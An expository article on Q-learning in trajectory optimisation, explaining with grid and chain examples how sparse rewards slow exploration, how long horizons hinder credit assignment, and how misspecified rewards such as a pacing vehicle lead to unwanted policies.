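# Q-learning with sparse and poorly specified rewards in trajectory optimisation

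## How Q-learning turns rewards into a trajectory

Q-learning is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its decisions by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. Christopher Watkins introduced it in his 1989 doctoral thesis at Cambridge. The algorithm learns to estimate how much reward will follow each available action in each situation. Choosing the action with the highest estimate at each step produces a path. Engineers have used this to find routes for drones and other vehicles, as an alternative to older methods of trajectory optimisation. Trajectory optimisation is the search for a sequence of actions that makes a whole path as good as possible. Q-learning learns which paths are good only from the reward, so a rare or badly chosen reward makes the path worse.

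### A vehicle on a grid

A vehicle starts in the bottom-left corner of a ten-by-ten grid and must reach a goal in the top-right corner, moving one cell north, south, east or west at a time. The cell it occupies is the *state* and the move is the *action*. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. After each move the vehicle receives a *reward*, a single number, which here is 1 for entering the goal and 0 for anything else. The *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions from the start of an attempt to its end. The shortest trajectory that reaches the goal has 18 moves. Position alone can serve as the state only because nothing else here affects what happens next. For a real drone, the state would also have to include speed, heading and perhaps battery charge.

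The vehicle aims to maximise the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less each later reward counts. With γ = 0.9, an 18-move trip has a value of 0.9¹⁷, or about 0.17, and a 20-move trip about 0.14, so the shorter path has the higher value even though both end in the same reward of 1. Murphy (2025) shows in *Reinforcement Learning* that at γ = 0 only the last move before the goal has any value. At γ = 1 every move in every cell has the same value, because the vehicle can always reach the goal eventually, so the values no longer indicate which way to go. As a rule of thumb, γ = 1 − 1/T suits a task that lasts about T steps. Below, *horizon* mostly means the number of steps over which information about value must travel, which is 18 on this grid and often hundreds or thousands in a flight.

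Classical trajectory optimisation starts from more knowledge than Q-learning does. The engineer has a model of the dynamics, which gives the next state for any state and action, and a cost (a reward with its sign reversed) defined along the whole path. The engineer then finds the actions that minimise total cost under that model. If the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic, the linear quadratic regulator computes the exact answer. For nonlinear dynamics, differential dynamic programming improves a reference trajectory through repeated local approximations. The output may be a fixed list of actions, whereas Q-learning produces a policy, which chooses each action based on the vehicle's current state.

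That difference matters when outcomes are uncertain. In Murphy's example, a first move "up" leads with equal probability to one of two states. Each state gives a reward of 30, but for opposite second moves. A fixed plan that begins with "up" averages 15, so the best fixed plan goes "down" for a guaranteed 20. A policy that chooses the second move based on the state reached earns 30 every time. Classical methods can recover much of this advantage by replanning after each step, so the more fundamental difference is that they use a model. A planner with a model and a cost function has the goal's location before the vehicle moves, while a Q-learning vehicle has to find the goal by reaching it.

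### The update rule

In its basic form Q-learning keeps a table with one number, the *Q-value*, for each combination of state and action. The Q-value Q(s,a) estimates the total discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. After every move the algorithm changes one entry:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here s is the state the vehicle was in, a the action it took, r the reward it received and s′ the state it reached. The term max Q(s′,a′) is the largest current Q-value among the actions a′ available in s′, or zero if s′ ends the attempt. The sum r + γ max Q(s′,a′) is the one-step training target. The bracket is the *TD error* (for "temporal difference"), the gap between the old estimate and this target, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the gap that the update closes. Because the target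 includes a learned estimate, the method learns partly from its own estimates, which is called *bootstrapping*. A small TD error therefore means only that neighbouring estimates are consistent with each other, and they may all be wrong.

Murphy traces the rule through a corridor of three cells that leads to a goal worth 1, with γ = 0.9, α = 1 and a table of zeros. On the first attempt, the vehicle wanders for a few moves before reaching the goal, and only the value of the final move changes, from 0 to 1. On the second attempt, the value of the move before it rises to 0.9, and on the third, the value of the move before that rises to 0.81. The highest-valued move in each cell now leads towards the goal, so following these moves from the far end produces the right trajectory. On the ten-by-ten grid, if a vehicle repeated one 18-move route, the value of its first move would stay at zero until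 the 18th successful trip.

While it learns, the vehicle does not have to take the action it currently estimates to be best, because the "max" refers to the best next action whether or not the vehicle takes it. This property, called *off-policy* learning, lets the vehicle try other actions. The usual method is *epsilon-greedy exploration*, in which the vehicle moves at random on a small fraction of steps, ε, and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value.

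In *Q-Learning* (1992), Watkins and Dayan proved that the table converges, with probability 1, to the true values of the best policy. The proof assumes a finite world, a separate table entry for each state-action pair, bounded rewards, and learning rates that shrink neither too fast nor too slowly (for each pair, their sum must be infinite and the sum of their squares finite). The vehicle must also try every action in every state infinitely often. Watkins and Dayan called this the "most important condition" and argued that no method could guarantee finding the best policy under weaker conditions when outcomes are random. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) points out that the learning-rate condition already implies this requirement, because the sum for a pair can be infinite only if the visits never stop. Epsilon-greedy exploration usually supplies those visits,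 but *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) describes an exception. If the vehicle enters a group of states with no exit and no goal, the attempt never ends, no new one begins, and the rest of the table stops improving. The classical theorem also sets no limit on how long convergence takes, and it can take very long when rewards are rare.

### What else goes by the name

A table doesn't work when the state is a camera image or a position measured to the centimetre, because the vehicle is almost never in the same state twice. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) replaced the table with a neural network, the deep Q-network (DQN), which takes the last four screens of a video game as input and outputs one Q-value per action. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared TD error. Consecutive moves are too similar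 to be good training data, so the program stores past moves from up to a million frames and trains on random batches of 32, a technique called experience replay. Epsilon fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first million of ten million training frames. The network beat all earlier methods on six of seven Atari games and a human expert on three. To keep training stable, Mnih and colleagues also set every positive reward to 1 and every negative one to −1, and acknowledged that this removed the difference between large and small rewards.

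The convergence proof does not apply to such networks. Combining an approximate value function with bootstrapping and off-policy data can make the estimates grow without bound, and Murphy reproduces a seven-state example in which this happens even though every reward is zero. A later version of DQN reduced this risk by computing its training targets from a frozen copy of the network that was updated only occasionally. Some games still remained difficult. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning in games, dates success across 57 Atari games to 2020, and the system that Murphy credits with superhuman scores on all of them needed 80 billion frames.

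*Offline* Q-learning works from a fixed set of recorded trajectories, such as flight logs, with no new trials. The "max" in its update can select actions that appear nowhere in the logs, whose high estimated values are little more than extrapolation. Ordinary training would expose an overrated action when the vehicle tried it, but offline training has no way to test it. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduces conservative Q-learning (CQL), which adds a penalty that lowers the values of actions the learned policy favours relative to those in the data. With a large enough penalty, the estimated value of the policy stays below its true value. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids evaluating unrecorded actions during value training and estimates what good behaviour could achieve from the upper range of the values of recorded ones.

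When actions are continuous, the "max" is taken over infinitely many options. A drone that can set its thrust to any level, for example, would have to solve an optimisation problem at every step to find the best action. *Actor-critic* methods such as DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) and SAC (soft actor-critic) train one network, the actor, to propose actions and another, the critic, to learn their Q-values.

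Researchers use these labels loosely. Murphy classes DDPG and SAC as policy-based methods although both learn a Q-function, and Kumar and colleagues use the name CQL for an actor-critic version as well as for Q-learning proper. Applied studies often call any of these methods "Q-learning" or "value-based", but a result for one may not hold for the others. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which the same studies often include for comparison, does not belong to this family. It learns a policy from fresh trials and estimates only the *advantage*, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same state.

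### Dense, sparse and misspecified rewards

The reward on the grid so far is *sparse*, meaning it is zero or constant almost everywhere and informative only at a rare event. A reward of −1 for every move until arrival would also be sparse, because it is the same in every direction. A *dense* reward gives useful feedback on most moves. For example, the designer might give +1 for each move that brings the vehicle closer to the goal and −1 for each move away from it, so even the first reward indicates whether the vehicle is heading the right way.

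A reward is *misspecified* when the behaviour that scores highest is not the behaviour the designer wants. Suppose the designer keeps the reward for moving closer to the goal but forgets the penalty for moving away. With γ = 0.99 and no time limit, a direct trip to the goal scores about 17, while driving to the cell next to the goal and then stepping back and forth forever scores about 58. A learner that settles on pacing has correctly solved the problem as written. Adding a bonus of 10 for arrival would not help, because the bonus would have to be nearly 49 for stopping at the goal to score higher. Murphy mentions a similar problem in simulated football, where a player rewarded for touching the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

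A reward can be sparse, misspecified, both or neither. The pacing vehicle's reward is dense but wrong. A sparse reward can also be wrong. If every 18-move route crosses cells where flying is forbidden, and the shortest legal route takes 20 moves, a reward of 1 for arrival that ignores the forbidden cells favours an illegal route.

Q-learning therefore depends on three separate conditions. First, the vehicle has to find the reward, which is the problem of exploration. If the table starts at zero and the vehicle never enters the goal, every TD error is zero and the table never changes, even if the reward is correct. Second, the updates have to pass the reward's value back to the early moves that made it possible, which is the problem of credit assignment. Finding the goal once is not enough, because each one-step update carries value back by a single move and errors can build up along the way.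 Third, the reward has to be correct. If it is misspecified, better exploration and faster credit assignment only bring the vehicle to the unwanted behaviour sooner.

Instead of writing a reward by hand, a designer can ask people to compare trajectories. A *preference* between two trajectories is a judgement that one is better than the other. A person shown the 18-move route through the forbidden cells and the 20-move route around them would pick the second, without having to decide how many points to deduct for a violation. People can compare whole trajectories or short segments, and their judgements can reflect features that no single step reveals. A preference does not indicate how much better the chosen path is or which of its moves made it better, so a learning method has to infer both from many comparisons, commonly with a statistical model called the Bradley–Terry model.

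## Theory: why a rare reward may never be found

Until the vehicle first enters the goal, every value in its Q-table stays at zero, so failed attempts do nothing to improve later ones. All actions tie for the highest Q-value, and the vehicle's path depends only on how the program breaks ties. If the program breaks them at random, the vehicle wanders at random whatever the value of ε. If it always takes the first action on its list, the vehicle repeats that action except on the small fraction of steps that ε makes random.

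How long blind search takes depends on what a wrong move costs. On the ten-by-ten grid, a wrong move costs a step or two. A vehicle that moves at random from corner to corner needs about 600 moves on average, if a move into a wall leaves it where it is. Now replace the grid with a chain of H steps. In each cell one of two actions advances the vehicle and the other returns it to the start, and the only reward is at the end. Let E(k) be the average number of random steps needed to get k cells along. To get one cell further, the vehicle first needs E(k) steps, then takes one more, and half the time that step sends it back to begin again:

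E(k+1) = E(k) + 1 + ½E(k+1), so E(k+1) = 2E(k) + 2

Since E(0) = 0, the average for the whole chain is 2^(H+1) − 2. That is 2,046 steps for H = 10 and about 2.1 million for H = 20. If the algorithm breaks ties in favour of the wrong action and ε = 0.1, the vehicle takes the right action only 5% of the time, and the ten-step chain takes about 11 trillion steps on average. Researchers call such chains combination locks and also use them to test algorithms in practice.

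### A penalty for every step

Suppose the designer replaces the goal reward with −1 for every move and leaves the initial values at zero. The reward is still sparse, but zero is now higher than the true value of any action, because every route takes at least one move. With a learning rate of 1, an action's entry falls to −1 or lower when the vehicle tries it, while untried actions stay at zero and so have the highest value. The vehicle therefore chooses an untried action whenever its current state has one. On the ten-step chain with γ = 1 and no random moves, it reaches the end on its 90th move even if every tie goes to the wrong action.

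The step penalty aids exploration only through the initial Q-values. For γ below 1, a step penalty with all Q-values starting at zero produces the same choices as a goal reward of 1 with all Q-values starting at 1/γ, because each Q-value in one version is a fixed linear function of its counterpart in the other. The vehicle explores well in both cases because its estimates start too high. If the designer kept the penalty but started every Q-value at −1,000, with γ = 0.9, the value of the first action tried would rise to −901 and the vehicle would keep repeating that action.

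Koenig and Simmons (1996) proved in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that a learner with no prior knowledge can find a goal in polynomial time if each action carries a penalty or the initial values are changed. Earlier work had concluded that such a learner needs at least exponential time, even when every action has a fixed outcome. *Exploration with and without a Map*, an earlier workshop paper by Koenig and Simmons, shows that with the penalty, Q-learning reaches a goal in a world with n states within a number of moves proportional to n³.

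The bound assumes that each action always has the same result, the vehicle knows exactly which state it is in, the world does not change, and every state can be reached from every other. For a real drone, gusts of wind, position errors and unrecoverable crashes break these conditions. The bound also covers only the first arrival at a goal, which may be by a poor route.

Within those assumptions, no algorithm that starts without knowledge of the world has a better worst case, up to a constant factor. Koenig and Simmons construct a world of n states in which any such algorithm can need (n³ − n)/6 moves, or 166,650 for 100 states. An algorithm that builds a map as it goes can do much better in particular worlds, because one-step Q-learning spends most of its moves in states it has already explored. In one example with 101 states, Q-learning can need at least 62,475 moves, while a version that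 uses its map to take the shortest known path to the next untried action never needs more than 3,974.

### What epsilon-greedy exploration can guarantee

Most applied work uses epsilon-greedy exploration without much thought to the initial values. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) examines when this is good enough. It covers "myopic" exploration, meaning any rule that only adds randomness around the action that currently has the highest value. Unlike the one-step update, the paper's algorithm refits all its Q-values to all the data so far after every attempt, working backwards from the last step. Value therefore travels the whole length of a trajectory at once, and any remaining slowness comes mainly from exploration.

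Their central quantity is the *myopic exploration gap*. Let f be the current Q-function, π the policy that takes its highest-valued actions, and V the average total reward of a policy in one attempt. For a table, the gap is

α(f) = the largest possible value of [V(π′) − V(π)] / √c

over all alternative policies π′ and all numbers c ≥ 1 that satisfy a condition on coverage: the exploring vehicle must visit each state-action pair at least 1/c times as often as π′ does, and at least 1/c times as often as π does. The numerator is the improvement on offer, and c measures how rarely exploration produces evidence of it. The gap is large when a few random moves can reveal a better policy, even one that is only slightly better. It is tiny when every improvement requires a long run of lucky moves.

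Dann and colleagues proved that the number of attempts on which the algorithm uses a poor policy is at most about H²d/α², times logarithmic factors. H is the number of steps in an attempt, α is the smallest gap among the poor policies, and d measures the complexity of the Q-functions (for a table, it is at most about the number of state-action pairs). The theorem requires that the function class can represent the true Q-values and every target that arises in training, a condition that a real neural network may not meet. The bound can also grow exponentially with H. With A actions, the general lower limit on α is proportional to (ε/A)^(H/2), so the bound can grow as (A/ε)^H.

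Three versions of a 13-step grid task show how much the reward matters. The moves and the best route are the same in each:

| Reward | Gap of the worst policies |
|---|---|
| Only at the goal | ½(ε/A)^(H/2) |
| Also a small reward every B steps along the best route | at least (1/2H)(ε/A)^(B/2) |
| Also small rewards along a trail that leads away from the goal | ½(ε/A)^(H/2) |

With four actions, ε = 0.1 and a small reward every two steps, the factor 1/α² is at most about 1.1 million. With a reward only at the goal, it is about 3 × 10²¹. A misleading trail of small rewards is as bad as no trail, because the vehicle learns to follow it to the end and then needs a long run of random moves to find the goal. This is a failure of exploration rather than a misspecified reward, because reaching the goal still scores highest.

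To show that the dependence on α is unavoidable, Dann and colleagues built a world from two parallel chains. The vehicle starts on the good chain and stays there as long as it takes action 1. Any other action moves it permanently to the bad chain. If it stays for L steps, it receives a reward of 1 with probability 3/8. Leaving earns a certain reward of 1/(8L) for each remaining step, or 1/8 in total if the vehicle leaves at once. On average, staying for all L steps is worth three times as much as leaving at once.

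The proof starts the algorithm with one recorded sample of every action, so that the choice of initial values cannot influence the result. With probability 5/8, the sample at the end of the good chain shows a reward of 0. The algorithm then estimates that leaving is slightly better than staying at every step. Only a new sample from the end of the chain can correct this, and the vehicle gets one only if its random moves select action 1 on all L steps, which has probability (ε/A)^L per attempt. With two actions, ε = 0.1 and L = 10, the average wait is about 10 trillion attempts. Joining many copies of this world makes the number of attempts also grow with the number of states, S, which gives a lower bound proportional to S/α².

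These theorems are about the exploration rule. Dann and colleagues exclude methods that track uncertainty. Q-learning is off-policy, so it can use such methods without changing its update. A good exploration rule would easily solve the two-chain world by returning to the end of the good chain until it had enough samples.

However, no exploration rule works everywhere. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) shows that any algorithm may have to try about half of all possible action sequences if only one of them leads to a reward. This does not contradict the n³ bound, because in the paper's example every sequence leads to a different state. A chain of 20 steps has 21 states, whereas a tree with 20 levels and two branches at each point has about a million. Clever exploration methods save time by keeping track of the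 states the vehicle has already visited, but in a tree the vehicle never reaches the same state by two routes.

### Why some sparse tasks are easy

DQN explores almost blindly at first yet solves many games, which worst-case analysis does not explain. Laidlaw and colleagues looked for a measure that would predict actual performance. They began with a simple algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy. At each step it tries every possible sequence of the next k actions, continues each one with random moves to the end of the attempt, and repeats this m times. It then fixes the first action of the sequence with the highest average total reward and moves on to the next step. For an attempt of H steps with A possible actions at each step, the algorithm uses H²Aᵏm moves in total, which equals H² × A^(k + log_A m). The *effective horizon* is the smallest exponent k + log_A m for which the algorithm finds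 the best policy at least half the time. It combines how far the algorithm has to plan ahead with how many random trials it needs to tell good actions from bad ones.

If a single sequence of actions leads to the only reward, the effective horizon is about as long as the task itself. But Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a bound for tasks whose only reward is for reaching a goal:

effective horizon ≤ 1 + log_A(log(2H)/p)

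After any action that leaves the goal reachable, random moves have at least probability p of reaching it in the time left. In one of the paper's examples, a vehicle in an empty five-by-five room can turn left, turn right or go forward, and has 100 steps to reach a green square. Its reward is as sparse as the chain's, but p is about 1 in 730, so the bound is 8.5. A more careful calculation brings the bound below 1.64. A sparse reward is therefore a serious obstacle only when random movement is unlikely to reach it. By this measure, a flight to a large target in open space should be much easier than one through a series of narrow gaps where any collision ends the attempt, even if both give a single reward on arrival.

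To test the idea, Laidlaw and colleagues computed complete tables for 155 deterministic tasks: 67 from Atari games, 55 from the Procgen games and 33 from a set of small grid worlds. In 104 of them, the best policy was to take the action that would have the highest average return if all later moves were random. PPO solved 80 of these 104 tasks but only 15 of the other 51. DQN found the best policy in 117 of the 155 tasks within five million steps. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the worst-case bound is about 10²⁵ steps, but the effective horizon is at most 10.2 and DQN needed fewer than 1.5 million steps.

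On the tasks that DQN solved, the number of steps it needed had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the bound based on the effective horizon, 0.58 with the best of the other bounds, and 0.15 with the worst-case bound. The advantage was much smaller for predicting whether DQN would succeed at all. Predictions based on the effective horizon were right 86% of the time, and those based on two older measures were right 85% of the time. Always predicting success would have been right 75% of the time.

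The measure also can't be computed exactly for a real flight, because that requires a full table of the task, which nobody has. It doesn't account for a neural network's ability to apply what it learned in one state to similar states, and the 2023 analysis covers only deterministic tasks with a finite set of actions. A follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), extends the analysis to random outcomes and again finds that PPO does best where a few steps of planning on top of random play are enough. Laidlaw and colleagues considered the bounds of Dann and colleagues impractical and often too loose to be informative, but in both accounts random exploration works when a short run of lucky moves is enough to reveal a better action.

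### Higher initial values and novelty bonuses

One remedy for blind search is to start with high Q-values. A designer who wants to keep the goal reward can set every entry to 1, so that each failed action drops below the untried ones. Dann and colleagues give an example of how much the initial values can matter. A vehicle descends a tree with H levels, earning +1 for the correct first turn and −1 if it later leaves the correct path. If every entry starts at 0, epsilon-greedy learning needs a number of attempts proportional to H/ε, because each wrong turn lowers an entry and leaves the correct turn with the higher value. With the same rewards and exploration rule but every entry starting at −1, a wrong turn leaves its entry unchanged, and the vehicle needs about 2^(H−2) attempts.

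High initial values are harder to maintain in a neural network, because an update for one state also changes the estimates for states the vehicle has never visited. Lobel, Gottesman and colleagues warn in *Optimistic Initialization for Exploration in Continuous Control* that the optimism can quickly disappear. To prevent this, they measure how far each state and action is from those already tried, and keep the estimates high where there is little experience nearby.

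Optimism also depends on the vehicle observing the rewards it receives. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes a corridor with a small coin at one end and a large coin at the other, where the learner can see what a coin is worth only if it first presses a button, which carries a penalty. High initial values are not enough in this setting, because the learner can try an action without seeing its reward.

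A *novelty bonus* is an extra reward for visiting unfamiliar states. The simplest version shrinks with the number of visits N to a state-action pair, such as β/√N, where β sets the size of the bonus. On the chain, the furthest cell reached so far would have the largest bonus, so the vehicle would be rewarded for returning there even before it had found the goal. When states almost never repeat exactly, as with camera images, a program can estimate novelty instead of counting visits. In one method, a network learns to predict the output of a second network with fixed random weights, and its prediction error serves as the bonus because the error tends to be larger for unfamiliar images.

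Such methods have much better theoretical guarantees than epsilon-greedy exploration. R-MAX, an algorithm that assumes the maximum reward for anything it has not tried enough, needs at most about S × A × H steps in a deterministic world, according to Laidlaw and colleagues. For the ten-step chain, that is roughly 200 steps, compared with an average of 2,046 for random choice. R-MAX is not a form of Q-learning, because it learns a model of the world, but it shows how much of the difficulty comes from the exploration rule. *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis*, an annotated list of theoretical results, traces how polynomial guarantees were extended from Koenig and Simmons's deterministic worlds to random ones, starting with work by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh in 1998.

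An exploration bonus directs the vehicle towards what is new, which may be unrelated to the task. A drone could spend a long time inspecting a large area even though its goal is close by. One alternative is to reward progress on intermediate goals. Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues did this in 2016 with a hierarchical version of DQN, in which one Q-function chooses a subgoal and another learns the moves that reach it. People can also guide exploration towards behaviour they consider promising by comparing trajectories.

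### Starting from a demonstration

A person or a planning program may be able to demonstrate a route to the goal, even if it is not the best one. *Fill in the Blanks* (Basiri Azad and Boedecker, 2025) uses a few such demonstrations to set the initial Q-values. If a demonstration ends in a reward of 1, each action along the way receives the value γ^k, where k is the number of further steps needed to reach the reward. All other entries start at zero, and ordinary Q-learning then updates the table. On the ten-by-ten grid, one 18-move demonstration would immediately fill in the values that the one-step rule needs 18 successful trips to pass back to the start.

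Basiri Azad and Boedecker first tested this on three versions of FrozenLake, a small grid world with holes in the ice and a reward only at the goal. They set the initial values from a single demonstration, ran the resulting epsilon-greedy policy 1,000 times with ε = 0.2, and measured how often it didn't take the best action. They used a separate table, trained for 100,000 attempts, to identify the best action in each cell.

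| Version | Wrong actions, table of zeros | Wrong actions, one demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 76% | 59% |
| Medium | 75% | 26% |
| Hard | 74% | 38% |

A table of zeros gives an error rate of about 75% because the vehicle chooses at random among four actions. The demonstration covers only some of the cells, and the error rate on the hard version was still 62% when Basiri Azad and Boedecker weighted all cells equally. It was 38% in actual runs because the vehicle spent more of its time near the demonstrated route. These figures describe the policy before any further learning, so they show a better start but not how much sooner Q-learning finds the best policy.

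For continuous actions, Basiri Azad and Boedecker compared a neural version of the method with TD3, an actor-critic algorithm closely related to DDPG, on two tasks: landing a spacecraft (LunarLander) and making a two-legged robot run (HalfCheetah). With sparse rewards, TD3 failed on both tasks, while the new method learned both from ten demonstrations. One demonstration was enough, but more made learning faster. Simply filling half of each training batch with demonstration data helped little, because most of the recorded moves still had a reward of zero. Successful but inefficient demonstrations also worked, but learning was slower on HalfCheetah and final results were slightly worse on LunarLander.

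The experiments used only three random seeds and two fairly simple tasks. The demonstrations came from a TD3 agent trained with dense rewards, which a designer facing a truly sparse task would not have, so a human pilot or a motion planner would have to provide them instead. The method also reduces the exploration problem but does not remove it. When the reward is zero everywhere except at the goal, the demonstrated actions have the highest values from the start, so the vehicle stays close to the demonstrated route and finds a shortcut only when a random move leads to one.

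## Theory: why a distant reward is hard to pass back

Even after the vehicle reaches the goal, by luck or with the help of a demonstration, Q-learning has to pass the reward back to the earlier moves through a chain of estimates as long as the trip.

### One move at a time

Take a corridor of five moves with a reward of 1 for the last, a discount factor of 0.9 and a table of zeros. The learning rate is 0.5, because a program needs a rate below 1 to average out random outcomes. If the program updates each value as the vehicle makes the move, the table develops like this:

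| Successful trips | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 | Move 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 5 | 0.021 | 0.137 | 0.405 | 0.731 | 0.969 |
| True value | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

On the second trip, the target for move 4 is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, because the vehicle makes that move before the value of move 5 rises to 0.75. The update raises the value of move 4 halfway from 0 to 0.45. The value of move 1 reaches half its true level after nine successful trips and 90% after 14. In a corridor of 500 moves, the value of move 1 would take 999 successful trips to reach half its true level.

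Experience replay speeds this up by reusing stored moves without new trips, but the order of the updates matters. With a learning rate of 1 and only these five moves in memory, a program that draws moves at random needs 25 updates on average to bring the reward back to move 1, because each of the five stages takes an average of five draws to find the one move that carries the value further. Updating the moves in order from last to first takes five updates. *Sample-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Episodic Backward Update* (2018) bases its training method on this backward order.

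In *ReversedQ*, Miskala-Dinç and Prins (2026) measured the effect of update order alone. They took a tabular algorithm that explores by randomising its Q-values and made it update those values from the last step of each attempt to the first. On a chain of 20 states with rewards only at the two ends, its score rose from 22% to 44%, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0% and the best policy 100%. On a five-step combination lock, it rose from 10% to 22%, but the confidence intervals overlapped.

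Replay is most useful when success is rare. *Convergence Results For Q-Learning With Experience Replay* (2021) proves that in a simple class of worlds with rare transitions, Q-learning may still be far from the true values after a limited time, but enough replay afterwards makes its estimates exact. However, a rare success is easy to miss in a large memory. If a single 500-move success is stored among a million moves, any given move appears in about one of every 31,000 random batches of 32. Tabular Q-learning would need about 16 million batches to pass the reward back along the whole trip. A neural network can be faster, because an update for one state also changes the estimates for similar states.

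### Small differences between actions

The vehicle can choose well with inaccurate values if the differences between actions are larger than the errors in the estimates. After five trips through the corridor, the value of move 1 is only 0.021, but every other action still has a value of zero. Over long distances, the differences become very small. With γ = 0.99, a move that starts 500 steps from a goal reward of 1 has a true value of about 0.0066. One wasted step lowers this by 1%, or about 0.00007, and a neural network's approximation error can easily exceed this difference.

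A higher discount factor helps only up to a point. For a goal T steps away, one wasted step lowers the return by γ^(T−1) × (1 − γ). This reduction is largest at γ = 1 − 1/T, the rule of thumb given earlier, and even then it is only about 1/(2.7T), or 0.0007 for 500 steps. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) notes that a low discount factor is not feasible when the task is long and the reward sparse, while a high one lets bias build up in the learned values.

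Replacing the goal reward with a penalty of −1 per step and setting γ = 1 does not solve the problem. The true value at distance T is then −T, and a step in the wrong direction always leaves the vehicle two steps worse off than a step in the right one. But errors also tend to grow with distance. Park, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *HIQL*, analysed a one-dimensional world where each value has an independent random error proportional to its size. If the typical error is a fraction σ of the true value, the probability of choosing the wrong direction is

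Φ(−√2 / (σ√(T² + 1)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With errors of 1%, the vehicle almost never chooses wrongly at 10 steps from the goal, but it does so 8% of the time at 100 steps and 39% at 500. The independence assumption probably makes this too pessimistic for a neural network, whose errors in neighbouring states are often similar and partly cancel when the vehicle compares them.

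Park and colleagues propose choosing a nearby subgoal first and then a move towards it, because values differ more between subgoals than between single moves. When the values have errors of 5% and the goal is 500 steps away, choosing moves directly is wrong 48% of the time, compared with at most 21% when using subgoals 20 steps away. *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that some of the noise remains, because the choice of subgoal still depends on values for a distant goal.

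Confusing two nearly equal actions can trap a vehicle if the errors in its estimates are fixed, because it then makes the same wrong choice every time. In the one-dimensional world, a vehicle that always follows the highest value would reach the first cell with a wrong estimate, step back, step forward again and never get past it. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) argues that such confusion does little harm in a single choice, and that biased estimates spreading from state to state are the greater danger.

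Small differences may not be the main reason that training fails. In *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) tested this on a chain of 50 states. They updated every state and action in turn, so exploration played no part. A table worked at every discount factor, but when neighbouring states shared parameters, performance collapsed below a certain discount factor. Multiplying all rewards by 100, which enlarged the differences by the same factor, did not help. Adding 100 to every value, which made the differences smaller relative to the values, did no harm.

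Van Seijen and colleagues concluded that the problem is how much the differences in value between actions vary from state to state. In the example with γ = 0.99, a wasted step next to the goal reduces the value by 0.01, about 150 times as much as one 500 steps away. An approximator that minimises its overall error tends to fit the large differences and neglect the small ones. They propose learning the logarithm of each value, so that a 1% difference has the same size everywhere.

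### How one-step errors add up

Estimates can also be nearly consistent from one step to the next and still be far off over a whole trip. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, derive an error law for a vehicle that follows a fixed policy along a chain of H steps, with no discounting and a known value at the end. Let Q(t) be the estimated value of the move at step t, V(t) its true value and r(t) its reward. The one-step residual, which is the TD error with its sign reversed, is

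e(t) = Q(t) − r(t) − Q(t+1)

The true values satisfy V(t) = r(t) + V(t+1). If D(t) = Q(t) − V(t) is the error in the value, then

e(t) = D(t) − D(t+1)

Adding these equations from the first step to the last cancels every intermediate term, and the error at the end is zero, so

D(0) = e(0) + e(1) + … + e(H−1)

The error at the start therefore equals the sum of all the later residuals, whatever the Q-values are.

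To estimate how large this sum will be, Xu and colleagues assume that the residuals average zero, have the same variance all along the chain and are at most weakly correlated. Their variance is then the TD loss L, the average squared residual that training tries to reduce. Random errors partly cancel, so their sum grows with the square root of their number:

typical error at the start ≈ √(H × L)

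For H = 1,000 and L = 0.01, a typical residual is 0.1 and the typical error at the start is about 3.2. If the reward is −1 per step, this error is small compared with the true value of −1,000, but large enough to hide the difference of 1 that a wasted step makes.

The error can exceed the square-root estimate. If every residual were +0.1, the loss would still be 0.01 but the error at the start would be 100. Residuals can share a sign like this when a network shrinks all its estimates towards zero while every reward is negative. Residuals that tend to alternate in sign cancel more completely. Residuals come from function approximation, unfinished training and the outdated frozen copy that supplies the targets, so a table trained to exact convergence has none. In the paper's tests on long chains, the error of one-step learning grew much faster than √H.

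Discounting limits the build-up, because later residuals count for less. With γ = 0.99 and L = 0.01, uncorrelated residuals produce a typical error of no more than about 0.7, however long the chain. But discounting also shrinks the signal. A goal reward of 1 that is 500 steps away has a value of only 0.0066, so an error of 0.7 would be about 100 times as large.

### Longer targets and imperfect data

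The chain can be shortened with an *n-step return*, a training target that sums n observed rewards and then adds a learned estimate of the remaining return. Each update then carries value back n moves, and only H/n residuals add up between the start and the goal.

A multi-step target also includes whatever the vehicle did after the first move, even if it was poor. Suppose a recorded flight begins with an excellent move and then circles for 20 steps. The one-step target assumes the best possible behaviour after the first move, but a 50-step target counts the circling against that move. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (Abraham, Shi and Finn, 2026) describes such targets as pessimistic because they partly evaluate a good action as if the vehicle would go on behaving as it did in the recording.

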